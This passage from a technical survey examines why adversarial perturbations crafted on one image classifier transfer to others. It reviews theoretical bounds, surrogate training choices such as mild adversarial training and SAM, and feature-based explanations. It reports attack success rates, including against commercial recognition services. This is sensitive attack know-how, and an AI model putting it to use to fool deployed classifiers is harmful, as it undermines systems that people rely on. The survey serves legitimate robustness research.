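Favourable numbers show how little this guarantees. Suppose both models are perfect on clean images and the attack always fools the surrogate, so $\alpha$, $\eta_F$ and $\eta_G$ are all 0. The attack cannot move an image further than its budget, so $c_F$ is at least $-\varepsilon$. For any reasonably accurate victim, $c_G$ is at most 0. Putting in the best value of each leaves

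$$1-\sqrt{2-2S}.$$

This bound is positive only if $S$ is above 0.5, and it reaches 50% only when $S$ is 0.875. When $S$ is 0.141, the average for the ordinary CIFAR-10 pair, the bound is -31%, which is uninformative because a probability is never negative. The true bound would be even lower because it uses the smallest similarity instead of the average. The bound therefore gives no guarantee of transfer between these two models, even though attacks between them often succeed.

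*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* restates the theorem with a tighter measure of smoothness, based on the curvature at images from the data distribution, but keeps the same similarity term and threshold of 0.5. Both papers base their conclusions on the fact that the bound rises with similarity, but a bound that rises from -40% to -30% still guarantees nothing. The theorem is a reason to measure gradient similarity, but experiments are needed to show that similarity matters.

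Yang and colleagues also proved an upper bound, which applies only to small perturbations:

$$\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{(1+\bar S)/2}\right)-\beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

In this formula, $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on clean images, $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model gives for the target label before the attack, $B$ is the largest gradient norm and $\bar S$ is the largest similarity. The constant $\beta$ limits how fast the gradients can change, so smoother models have a smaller $\beta$. Similarity has a fairly weak effect on the bound. With $\ell_{\min} = 5$, $\varepsilon B = 1$, $\beta\varepsilon^2 = 0.1$ and $\xi_F + \xi_G = 0.2$, the bound is 6.9% for identical gradients and 6.3% for perpendicular ones.

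Smoothness matters in these theorems because it makes the gradients at an image a better guide to how a model behaves across the whole perturbation budget. Two rough models can have perpendicular gradients at an image and still have decision boundaries that lie close together near it, so an attack may transfer anyway. Smoothness therefore helps a defender whose models have unrelated gradients, but it also helps an attacker whose surrogate has gradients similar to the victim's. Yang and colleagues used this to train ensembles of smooth, dissimilar models, which resisted eight direct attacks better than six earlier kinds of ensemble did.

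### Surrogates trained on altered pictures and labels

To test the hypothesis about distribution shift, *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* used four common methods of data augmentation, which change the training data to help a model generalise:

- Cutout hides a random region of each picture.
- Mixup blends two pictures, and blends their labels in the same proportions.
- CutMix pastes part of one picture into another and divides the label between them.
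- Label smoothing leaves the pictures alone but moves some of the label's probability from the correct class to the others.

The CIFAR-10 surrogates were ResNet-18 networks trained at several strengths of each method, with three random seeds per setting. The next table shows results against a VGG-16 victim with ordinary training. The similarity figures come from a single strength of each method, and the success rates are for untargeted PGD at 8/255.

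| Surrogate's training | Gradient similarity | Success, weakest setting | Success, strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 71.4% | – |
| Cutout | 0.103 | 71.9% | 53.1% |
| Label smoothing | 0.047 | 44.8% | 46.8% |
| CutMix | 0.036 | 37.6% | 15.7% |
| Mixup | 0.035 | 49.1% | 27.6% |

All four methods lowered gradient similarity, and all but the weakest form of Cutout made attacks transfer less often. The methods that alter labels lowered similarity most. The paper takes this as a sign that changing labels affects gradients more than changing images does. That may be true, but there is no common scale for comparing how strongly a method hides part of an image with how strongly another smooths a label.

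The researchers repeated the experiment on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, starting from networks already trained on all of ImageNet. Cutout then had almost no effect on similarity. They suggest that hiding part of an image doesn't make a network forget what it learned from whole images. If so, pre-training could also protect an attacker from some of the effects of a mismatch in later training data, as the medical experiments suggested.

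Across all the surrogates, including some trained with other methods, gradient similarity correlated with attack success on CIFAR-10 at 0.59 to 0.92, depending on the victim and the budget. Smoothness correlated with it at 0.42 to 0.77. Together, the two explained 77% to 92% of the variance in success on CIFAR-10 and 69% to 85% on ImageNette. Accuracy correlated much more weakly, but that may be simply because the researchers kept only accurate surrogates.

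The perturbation budget changes which property matters more. Against the DenseNet-121 victim, the correlation for gradient similarity fell from 0.88 at 4/255 to 0.59 at 16/255, while that for smoothness rose from 0.42 to 0.70. This makes sense because gradient similarity is measured at the original image, and a larger budget lets the attack move further from that image. At very large budgets, such as the 0.3 that Richards and colleagues used, gradient similarity at the clean image may be a poor predictor of the outcome.

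### Copying the victim's training can backfire

If mismatched training were the main obstacle, an attacker who knew that the victim had been trained with CutMix should use CutMix as well. This turns out to be bad advice. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* compared ordinary surrogates with surrogates that had the same kind of training as the victim:

| Victim's training | Similarity, ordinary surrogate | Similarity, matched surrogate | Success, ordinary surrogate | Success, matched surrogate |
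|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 0.056 | 0.064 | 79.5% | 54.6% |
| Mixup | 0.038 | 0.160 | 69.3% | 54.4% |
| Label smoothing | 0.014 | 0.022 | 72.3% | 46.7% |
| Cutout | 0.135 | 0.140 | 76.3% | 79.1% |
| Mild adversarial training | 0.131 | 0.178 | 51.3% | 77.0% |

The matched surrogate's gradients were always more similar to the victim's, as the distribution shift hypothesis predicts. But for CutMix, Mixup and label smoothing, it was much worse at fooling the victim. The Mixup result is especially hard to explain with the first-order account, because matching quadrupled the gradient similarity and success still fell by 15 points.

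Smoothness can explain part of this. On CIFAR-10, CutMix and Mixup mostly made the surrogates rougher, so their gradients were a less reliable guide away from the original image. One comparison almost isolates the effect. A surrogate trained with two methods that encourage smoothness had a similarity of 0.064 to the CutMix victim, the same as the CutMix surrogate. It fooled that victim 97.6% of the time, compared with 54.6%. (The two methods were sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, which looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much, and a penalty on how quickly the network's outputs change with the image.)

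The results for label smoothing are harder to explain. It made surrogates smoother, and the matched surrogate also had slightly more similar gradients, so on both counts it should have transferred better than the ordinary one. Part of the reason may be that the gradients of a label-smoothed model guide PGD badly. Against the ordinary VGG-16 victim, mild label smoothing of the surrogate cut PGD's success rate from 71.4% to 44.8%. With AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and does not rely only on gradients, the difference was much smaller (54.5% against 49.7%) and within the variation between seeds.

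The low similarities for victims trained with label smoothing may also be misleading. Label smoothing trains a model to spread the remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes, so its gradient pushes an image towards all of them rather than mostly towards the most plausible ones. The cosine similarity between its gradient and an ordinary model's could then be low even if both models used nearly the same features to tell a cat from a dog. A class-by-class comparison of gradients would test this.

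Data augmentation is also an artificial shift. Both models' training data still comes from the same CIFAR-10 photographs, and with label smoothing the pictures are identical. An attacker who collects their own data has different photographs, perhaps from another camera or country, with ordinary labels. A more realistic test would train the models on separate collections of the same classes, such as the pictures that Alecci and colleagues gathered from Google and Bing, and measure both gradient similarity and attack success. Until someone does this, the experiments are better evidence about how to train a surrogate than about how much transfer weakens when the attacker lacks the victim's data.

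### Why slightly robust surrogates transfer well

Adversarial training is the clearest case in which a surrogate trained on shifted data can do better than one trained on the victim's own distribution. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) attacked many ImageNet classifiers using ResNet-50 surrogates trained to resist perturbations of different sizes. They chose 1,000 images, each from a different class, assigned each a random target class and ran the attack for 300 steps with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The table shows the targeted success rate by the L2 budget used in the surrogate's adversarial training, for whichever of the loss functions they tried worked best on ordinary surrogates.

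| Victim | 0 (ordinary training) | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

An L2 budget of 0.1, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes each value by less than a tenth of one brightness step. Training with this budget still raised attack success against VGG-16 from 40.0% to 78.8%. For convolutional victims, the best training budget was close to 0.1, and larger budgets lowered success. The two transformers in the table were easier to fool with a budget of 1.

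*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* explains the rise and fall as a trade-off. Adversarial training minimises the highest loss within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each training image. If the image is near a minimum of the loss, the gradient there is close to zero, and the increase from the worst perturbation is about

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta)-L(x)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\varepsilon^2,$$

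where $\sigma$ is again the largest curvature. Keeping this increase small means keeping the curvature small, so adversarial training makes the model smoother. In the experiments, most of the gain in smoothness came at small training budgets, while gradient similarity to ordinary victims kept falling as the budget grew. A little adversarial training therefore gives the attacker a much smoother surrogate at a small cost in similarity. With more, the cost goes on rising after the benefit has levelled off.

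The same pattern appeared on commercial image-recognition services. At 16/255, attacks from an ordinary ImageNette surrogate fooled Alibaba's service 52.2% of the time. The rate rose to 82.6% with mild adversarial training of the surrogate, but was only 60.0% with stronger training. On Amazon's service, the corresponding rates were 13.4%, 24.0% and 16.0%. These results conflict with the earlier conclusion of Mao and colleagues that adversarial training has no strong relation to success against real services. An experiment that combined mild and strong training would miss the effect, because mild training helps and strong training may not.

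Springer and colleagues give a different explanation. They think a slightly robust network shares features with every ordinary network they tested, while two ordinary networks may share far fewer. A very robust network ignores many of the fragile features that ordinary victim networks use, so attacks computed on it leave those features unchanged. Their explanation is compatible with the trade-off, because networks that use the same features should also tend to have similar gradients. But it accounts for diverging gradients without relying on how far the perturbed training images are from natural ones.

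*Defense That Attacks* (2025) extends the comparison to newer architectures. The researchers adversarially trained 36 models to resist changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, but used only part of this collection to test transfer. They attacked 16 victims from eight surrogates, which were four architectures with either ordinary or adversarial training. These are the averages, with the share of correct answers lost worked out from the victims' average accuracy before and after the attack:

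| Surrogate's training | Victim's training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

The paper's most striking result is how well attacks from hardened models work on other hardened models, but this partly reflects how it reports success. Attacks from hardened surrogates lowered accuracy by about 51 points on hardened victims and 52 points on ordinary ones, so they did more damage to hardened victims only relative to those victims' lower starting accuracy. Comparing surrogates gives a much clearer result. Attacks from ordinary surrogates removed 25% of hardened victims' correct answers, while attacks from hardened surrogates removed 80%. The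 matched surrogate is more effective here, as in the CIFAR-10 results for adversarial training.

Adversarially trained surrogates had only a modest advantage against ordinary victims, and none when the surrogate and victim had closely related architectures. DenseNet-201 kept 8.5% accuracy against attacks from an ordinary DenseNet-121 and 12.0% against attacks from an adversarially trained one. The larger EfficientNet and vision transformer were also more vulnerable to an ordinary surrogate from their own family. Closely related models probably have similar gradients already, so adversarial training has more similarity to destroy. The study used a single training budget, so its results don't establish where the best trade-off lies.

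### Do surrogates that generalise better also transfer better?

Wang and Farnia (2022), in *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, argued that attacks transfer better when the surrogate used to create them generalises better. They applied spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer of the surrogate can amplify its input, and found that both generalisation and transfer improved. The idea is attractive because a surrogate that has learned general patterns instead of the details of its own training set should have more in common with other models.

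The CIFAR-10 surrogates in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* do not fit this rule. The generalisation gap in the table is training accuracy minus test accuracy, so a smaller gap means better generalisation. Success is again measured with untargeted PGD against the VGG-16 victim at 8/255.

| Surrogate's training | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 5.6 points | 71.4% |
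| Strong Mixup | 96.1% | 3.9 points | 27.6% |
| Strong CutMix | 95.9% | 4.1 points | 15.7% |
| SAM | 95.2% | 4.8 points | 94.1% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 92.8% | 7.2 points | 93.2% |

Mixup and CutMix produced the surrogates that generalised best and transferred worst. Penalising the input gradient had the opposite effect, and SAM improved both generalisation and transfer. The paper attributes Wang and Farnia's result to spectral normalisation also limiting the input gradient, which makes the surrogate smoother. The better transfer could come from this smoothness, with better generalisation as a side effect. This seems to be a valid objection to a general rule that better generalisation improves transfer, but it leaves open whether generalisation would help if smoothness and similarity stayed the same.

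Vision transformers may be another example. Developers usually pre-train them on very large datasets and then use strong augmentation, including Mixup. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* compared a transformer trained this way with one trained from scratch using SAM. The SAM version was less accurate on clean images (80.2% against 84.5%), but attacks crafted on it succeeded more often against all six victim models, in one case raising the success rate from 23.8% to 48.4%. The two transformers differed in pre-training, augmentation and training method, so the comparison cannot show that augmentation was the cause.

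Theoretical work on smoothness and complexity hasn't settled the matter. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2025) derives a bound for attacks that use several surrogates, and recommends simpler surrogates if the existing ones overfit. This agrees with Wang and Farnia on overfitting, but does not imply that every method of reducing overfitting will help. In *Transferability Bound Theory*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) question a related belief, that adversarial examples transfer better if the loss around them is flat. They point out that this idea is more popular than its theoretical support justifies.

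The method used to improve a surrogate's generalisation probably affects transfer more than how well the surrogate generalises. In Bortsova and colleagues' retinal experiments, training a surrogate on more photographs of the same kind made its attacks stronger. CutMix also improves test accuracy, but it trains the surrogate on images that the victim may never see, which could weaken transfer.

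## Do shared features explain why attacks transfer?

Gradient similarity measures how similarly two models respond to the same small changes, but it doesn't explain why separately trained models respond alike. The best-known explanation is that models trained on similar data learn the same patterns. Some of these patterns predict the label well but are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them, which causes errors in every model that relies on them. The evidence supports a modest version of this claim. Standard attacks change patterns useful for classification, and perturbations designed not to change those patterns hardly transfer. But models can also learn different fragile patterns from the same images, in which case attacks may not transfer between them.

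### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave this explanation a precise form. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

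$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0.$$

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. Suppose an animal's shape and a faint texture in its fur both have a usefulness of 0.8. Images naturally vary with a standard deviation of 10 along the direction that measures shape and 0.2 along the direction that measures texture. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can change the scaled shape feature by 0.05 and the scaled texture feature by 2.5. This lowers the usefulness of shape to 0.75 and that of texture to -1.7, so texture now predicts the wrong class.

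Ordinary training rewards accuracy on natural images, where the two features are equally useful, so it doesn't discourage a network from using the texture. A second network trained on other images from the same distribution will probably learn to use the texture too. An attack that reverses the texture should then fool both networks.

### Learning from mislabelled images

If attacks work by changing useful features, a network should be able to learn something true from the perturbations alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this as follows:

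1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier.
2. For each training image, choose a class $t$, either at random or as the next class in the list.
3. Use targeted PGD to perturb the image until the classifier outputs $t$.
4. Label the perturbed image $t$.
5. Train a new network on these images and labels, then test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

The L2 budget was 0.5 on CIFAR-10, or about 2.3 of 255 brightness steps if the change is spread evenly over the image. It was 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine kinds of animal. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, since the next-class rule labels every CIFAR-10 cat "deer".

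| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score about 10% on either dataset, so the networks learned a good deal about real animals and vehicles from labels that look wrong.

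Robust features can still weakly predict the random labels, because the attack also moves them a little. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and -1 for dogs, and the attack can move it by 0.1 towards the assigned label. Half of the images labelled "cat" are then cats with a value of 1.1 and half are dogs with a value of -0.9, so they average 0.1. Images labelled "dog" average -0.1, and a network could learn the robust feature from this small difference. Goh (2019) estimated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such leakage accounts for at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy on the random-label set.

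Giving each image the next class's label prevents the robust feature from helping the network classify clean images correctly. If cats and dogs swap labels, the images labelled "cat" all have a robust-feature value of -0.9, so a network that relied on this feature would label clean cats as dogs. On CIFAR-10, the network trained this way gave the correct label to 43.7% of clean test images and the next class's label to only 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues built the same kind of training set using an adversarially trained classifier, whose predictions such small perturbations seldom change, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. The useful information therefore came from the perturbations that fool an ordinary classifier.

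Eric Wallace raised another possible reading in a published comment, that the new network copies the old one, whose outputs determined the perturbations. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that the experiment works across architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights. If it copies features instead, those features must work on real images, which is what the researchers set out to show.

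Ilyas and colleagues also used the next-class set to test transfer. They trained five architectures on it and found that the better an architecture did on the ordinary test images, the more often attacks from the original ResNet-50 transferred to an ordinarily trained network of that architecture. We would expect this if transfer depends on learning the same fragile features. But the correlation covers only five architectures, and some of them may resemble ResNet-50 in other ways that help both learning and transfer. All of the networks' training data also came from the same dataset, so the test provides little evidence about attackers with different data.

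### Perturbations built not to transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can succeed without these features. For a network $f$, an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and a target class $t$, the attack lowers

$$L(f(x),t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i(x),y),$$

where $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$ are ten more ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. The first term makes the attacked network output the target class. The second keeps the other ten networks correct, so it penalises any change that they would recognise as evidence for another class.

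Nakkiran then tested the perturbed images on a newly trained network outside the group of ten and used them to repeat the next-class training experiment. The perturbations were limited to 8/255 in L∞ norm and 2.5 in L2 norm.

| | PGD, L∞ | Adjusted attack, L∞ | PGD, L2 | Adjusted attack, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted success on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Targeted success on a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% | 82.5% | 1.7% |
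| Correct labels after training on the perturbed images | 23.7% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Next-class labels after the same training | 40.4% | 75.9% | 27.3% | 70.8% |

The adjusted attack fooled the network it was made against almost every time but almost never fooled a new one. A network trained on the attack's images had 2.5% accuracy, well below chance, because it learned the features people see in the pictures and associated them with the next class's label.

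The two groups of researchers mostly agree, despite the article's title. Engstrom and colleagues say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also point out that the adjusted attack falls on the same trend line as their five architectures, since it barely transfers and models learn almost nothing from its examples. This result supports the shared-feature account. It can't prove that learnable features cause transfer, because the adjustment removed both together, but any other cause of transfer would have had to disappear at the same time.

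Nakkiran also built a dataset that contains no fragile pattern but on which a network still becomes fragile. Its images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted nearly all 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. After a single pass through the data the network was still robust, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

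### How common are the two kinds?

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often an ordinary attack produces each kind. They call an adversarial example a bug if it exploits a quirk of one trained network without adding or removing features of the data. Their measure works in four steps:

1. Train four more copies of the attacked network from different random weights.
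2. Average the copies' class probabilities for the clean image, and do the same for the perturbed one.
3. Compute the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages, which is 0 if they are identical and grows as they differ.
4. Divide by the typical distance between clean images from the original class and the attacker's class.

A score near 1 means the copies respond to the perturbation as they would to a real change of class, while a score near 0 means they hardly respond, so the weakness is specific to the attacked network. The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10, for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and a targeted 100-step PGD attack. SAM is the training method from the previous section that looks for weights in flat regions of the loss.

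| Budget | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Bugs were the majority at a budget of 1/255 and almost absent at 8/255. Large budgets let the attack change real features, and the gradient seems to point towards these when the budget is large enough to change them. The high shares for the adversarially trained network are based on fewer successful attacks, because it still labelled 61.6% of images correctly at 8/255, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network.

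The measure alone can't show that features cause transfer, because it defines an attack as using features if the attack transfers to copies. Crawford and colleagues therefore looked for independent evidence. They applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training to perturbed images. Images from ordinary PGD kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Those from Nakkiran's attack kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time. A network trained to ignore such edits should still recognise a real feature after them, so this result supports the distinction. They also repeated the earlier training experiments. Training on ordinary perturbations with next-class labels gave 33.4% test accuracy, and using the non-transferring kind gave 7.8%.

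The copies all learned from the same images as the attacked network, so a pattern that exists only in those images, and not in the wider distribution, would count as a feature of the data. Training the copies on a separate half of the dataset would reveal such patterns. An attacker without the victim's data would most like to know how common these patterns are.

The measure also only partly explains why SAM surrogates transfer so well. An attack should transfer better when less of it exploits quirks specific to the surrogate, and SAM did reduce the share of bugs at small budgets. But SAM surrogates also did much better than ordinary ones at 8/255, where Crawford and colleagues found almost no bugs even with ordinary training.

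### Robust features transfer too

Mild adversarial training of the surrogate improves transfer, even though it discourages the surrogate from using the most fragile features. This suggests that transfer does not depend only on those features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), an earlier paper by Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, proposed that robust features are more universal than non-robust ones, which would explain the improvement.

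Springer and colleagues later studied the victim's representation layer, whose features the output layer uses to choose a class. They found that attacks from slightly robust surrogates transfer a broader set of these features than attacks from ordinary or very robust ones. The attacks from slightly robust surrogates depend less on a few highly vulnerable features that a given victim may lack.

*Defense That Attacks* reports that adversarially trained models rely more on whole objects and less on local textures and backgrounds than ordinary models do. Its evidence is a set of attribution maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a model's answer. Two models can rely on the same part of a picture but use different patterns in it, so the maps are weak evidence that models share features.

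Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared the image regions to which classifiers are most sensitive. These regions had close to zero similarity between two ordinary classifiers and between an ordinary and a robust one, but positive similarity between robust classifiers, even with different architectures. Plain PGD transferred between robust classifiers about as well as OPS, the elaborate attack that leads the benchmark on ordinary ones. So ordinary models trained on the same data may have fewer fragile features in common than the original account suggests, and a good surrogate relies on the features that are more widely shared.

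### Moving along the difference of class means

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) asked whether attacks inevitably transfer between accurate but fragile models. They first measured the distance between two models' decision boundaries. On MNIST, an attack had to move an image by an average L2 distance of 1.64 to cross the surrogate's boundary, and the victim's boundary was only 0.32 from the surrogate's in the same direction. A perturbation slightly larger than the minimum should therefore cross both. This fits the results of Szegedy and colleagues, who found that the smallest perturbations that fooled one model transferred poorly to others until enlarged.

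The attacker also has many directions to choose from. For two simple networks, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 perpendicular directions per image that fooled the surrogate, and 25 of them also fooled the victim. For two convolutional networks, the figures were 15 and 2.

They then studied a perturbation that needs no surrogate at all. Take the average image of each class and move a picture from its own class's average towards the other's. Suppose an image has just two pixels, with averages of (1, 1) for class A and (-1, -1) for class B. An image of class A has the values (1.2, 0.8), and the attacker subtracts 1.5 from both pixels, which gives (-0.3, -0.7). Three linear classifiers output A when their score is positive:

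| Weights | Cosine with the difference of means | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.71 | 1.2 | -0.3 |
| (1, 2) | 0.95 | 2.8 | -1.7 |
| (2, -1) | 0.32 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

The same change fools the first two classifiers, although they use the pixels differently. The third relies mostly on the difference between the two pixels, which the change doesn't affect.

For models that first compute features $\phi(x)$ and then apply a linear classifier to them, Tramèr and colleagues proved that two conditions are enough. The classifier's weights must point sufficiently along the difference between the class means in feature space, with a cosine $\Delta$ much larger than the model's error rate. The feature map must also roughly preserve the direction of the shift. If the shift moves an image's features by $\alpha$ along half the difference of means and by $\beta$ sideways, both in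 units of that half-difference, the second condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[-y\,\alpha]\ \ge\ 1+\frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[|\beta|\big].$$

The left side is the average movement towards the wrong class. With $\Delta=0.5$, it must be at least 1 plus the average sideways movement. With $\Delta=0.2$, each unit of sideways movement requires four more units towards the wrong class. Even when this condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that the shift fools the model with probability above zero.

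Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST's 3s and 7s with a shift of L2 length 4, which left the digits easy to read.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, shifted | $\Delta$ | Feature map meets the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Simple neural network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

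The convolutional network had the best-aligned weights but was the hardest to fool, because its features did not preserve the shift. The theorem is therefore least informative about modern image classifiers, which are convolutional networks or transformers.

### A dataset on which attacks fail to transfer

Adversarial examples normally transfer between linear and quadratic models trained on the same images of 3s and 7s, at rates above 60%. Tramèr and colleagues altered two pixels in the centre of each image so that their values had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7.

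The product of the two pixels now identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can compute this product and relies on it. A linear model can only add the pixels with fixed weights and cannot determine from this sum whether their signs agree, so it still uses the shape of the digit. Changing the signs in the centre fools only the quadratic model, while the usual gradient attack on the linear model does not affect the quadratic one. An attacker has to combine both perturbations to fool both models.

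Attacks didn't transfer between the two models, even though both were trained on the same images and classes and had high accuracy. Sharing data is therefore not enough, and the models must also be able to learn the same patterns from it. The dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset behaves this way. But differences in which patterns models can learn are one possible reason why architecture mattered so much in the medical and two-class experiments.

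### Interference between crowded features

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, look at how a network stores features, which the accounts so far take as given. A layer with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions. To represent more than $m$ features, the network must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Evidence for one feature then changes the reading of others. An attacker can exploit this by making many small changes to features unrelated to the two classes concerned.

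A network can store evidence for four classes in two dimensions by placing A opposite C and B opposite D. Its score for A is then the evidence for A minus the evidence for C, and its score for B is the evidence for B minus the evidence for D. The best attack for turning an A into a B removes evidence for A and D and adds evidence for B and C. A second network could instead place A opposite D and B opposite C.

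| | Original image | Perturbed image |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for A, B, C, D | 0.90, 0.50, 0.00, 0.20 | 0.74, 0.66, 0.16, 0.04 |
| First network's scores for A and B | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.62 |
| Second network's scores for A and B | 0.70, 0.50 | 0.70, 0.50 |

The perturbed image still contains more evidence for A than for any other class, but the first network outputs B. In the second network, the four changes cancel out. Attacks transfer if the two networks arrange their features in the same way, and Stevinson and colleagues proved that rotating the whole arrangement does not affect transfer.

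They argue that the data determine how a network arranges its features, because the network benefits when features that often occur together don't interfere with each other. To test this, they trained small networks to represent seven classes in two dimensions, then compared 45 pairs of networks that had started from different random weights. When evidence for each class occurred independently, the networks chose different arrangements and 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When each class tended to occur with its neighbours in a fixed ring, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

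The evidence from real images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. The correlation between the overlap of class directions and an attack's effect on uninvolved classes was 0.89 when that layer had two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The two-dimensional version was only 58.7% accurate, so the theory works best on a network with little practical use. Strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, produced a similar effect without a narrow layer, which makes the result more relevant to ordinary training. Networks with different random weights also arranged the classes very similarly, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99 on CIFAR-10, which is indirect evidence about transfer.

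Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, say superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They found that PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage of an ImageNet classifier from 126 to 351, as we would expect if attacks work through many interfering features. However, one-step FGSM raised it only to 128. They also could not change the amount of superposition in a real network to observe the effect. Stevinson and colleagues make the weaker claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

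Superposition can also account for the relabelling experiment. In the four-class example, the attack adds some real evidence for B, so a network trained on such images with the label B could learn something true about B. Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of the pattern in the data, while Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with.

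### What happens when images or classes differ

None of these experiments varied the overlap in images or classes between surrogate and victim, but each account implies something about it.

| Account | Different images, same distribution | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile but predictive features | Attacks transfer, because the features belong to the distribution | Attacks transfer if the same features help to predict both sets of labels |
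| Difference of class means | Attacks transfer, because the averages hardly change | Attacks transfer if the differences between classes point in similar directions |
| Superposition | Attacks transfer, because the same features occur together | Attacks may fail even on shared classes, because the other classes alter the arrangement |

All three correctly predict that attacks can transfer without shared images, but they don't predict how much sharing images helps. In the MNIST experiment, attacks transferred much better when the surrogate and victim were trained on the same half of the data. Crawford and colleagues' bugs can't explain this difference, since by definition even a copy trained on the same images doesn't share them. The most likely cause is a third kind of weakness, which networks learn from their particular training images, much as Nakkiran's network did from wrong labels. Such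 weaknesses should matter less with more training data. This fits the medical results, where removing all shared images barely weakened attacks in radiology and pathology when the surrogate and victim had different architectures.

The effect of pre-training fits the shared-feature account better. Two networks pre-trained on ImageNet should keep some of the same fragile features after they specialise. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that shared pre-training was strongly associated with transfer, but the pattern varied by attack. A shared network design mattered more for AA, while shared pre-training and training data mattered more for CW–EOT. Two models may therefore share several sets of weaknesses, and different attacks may exploit different ones.

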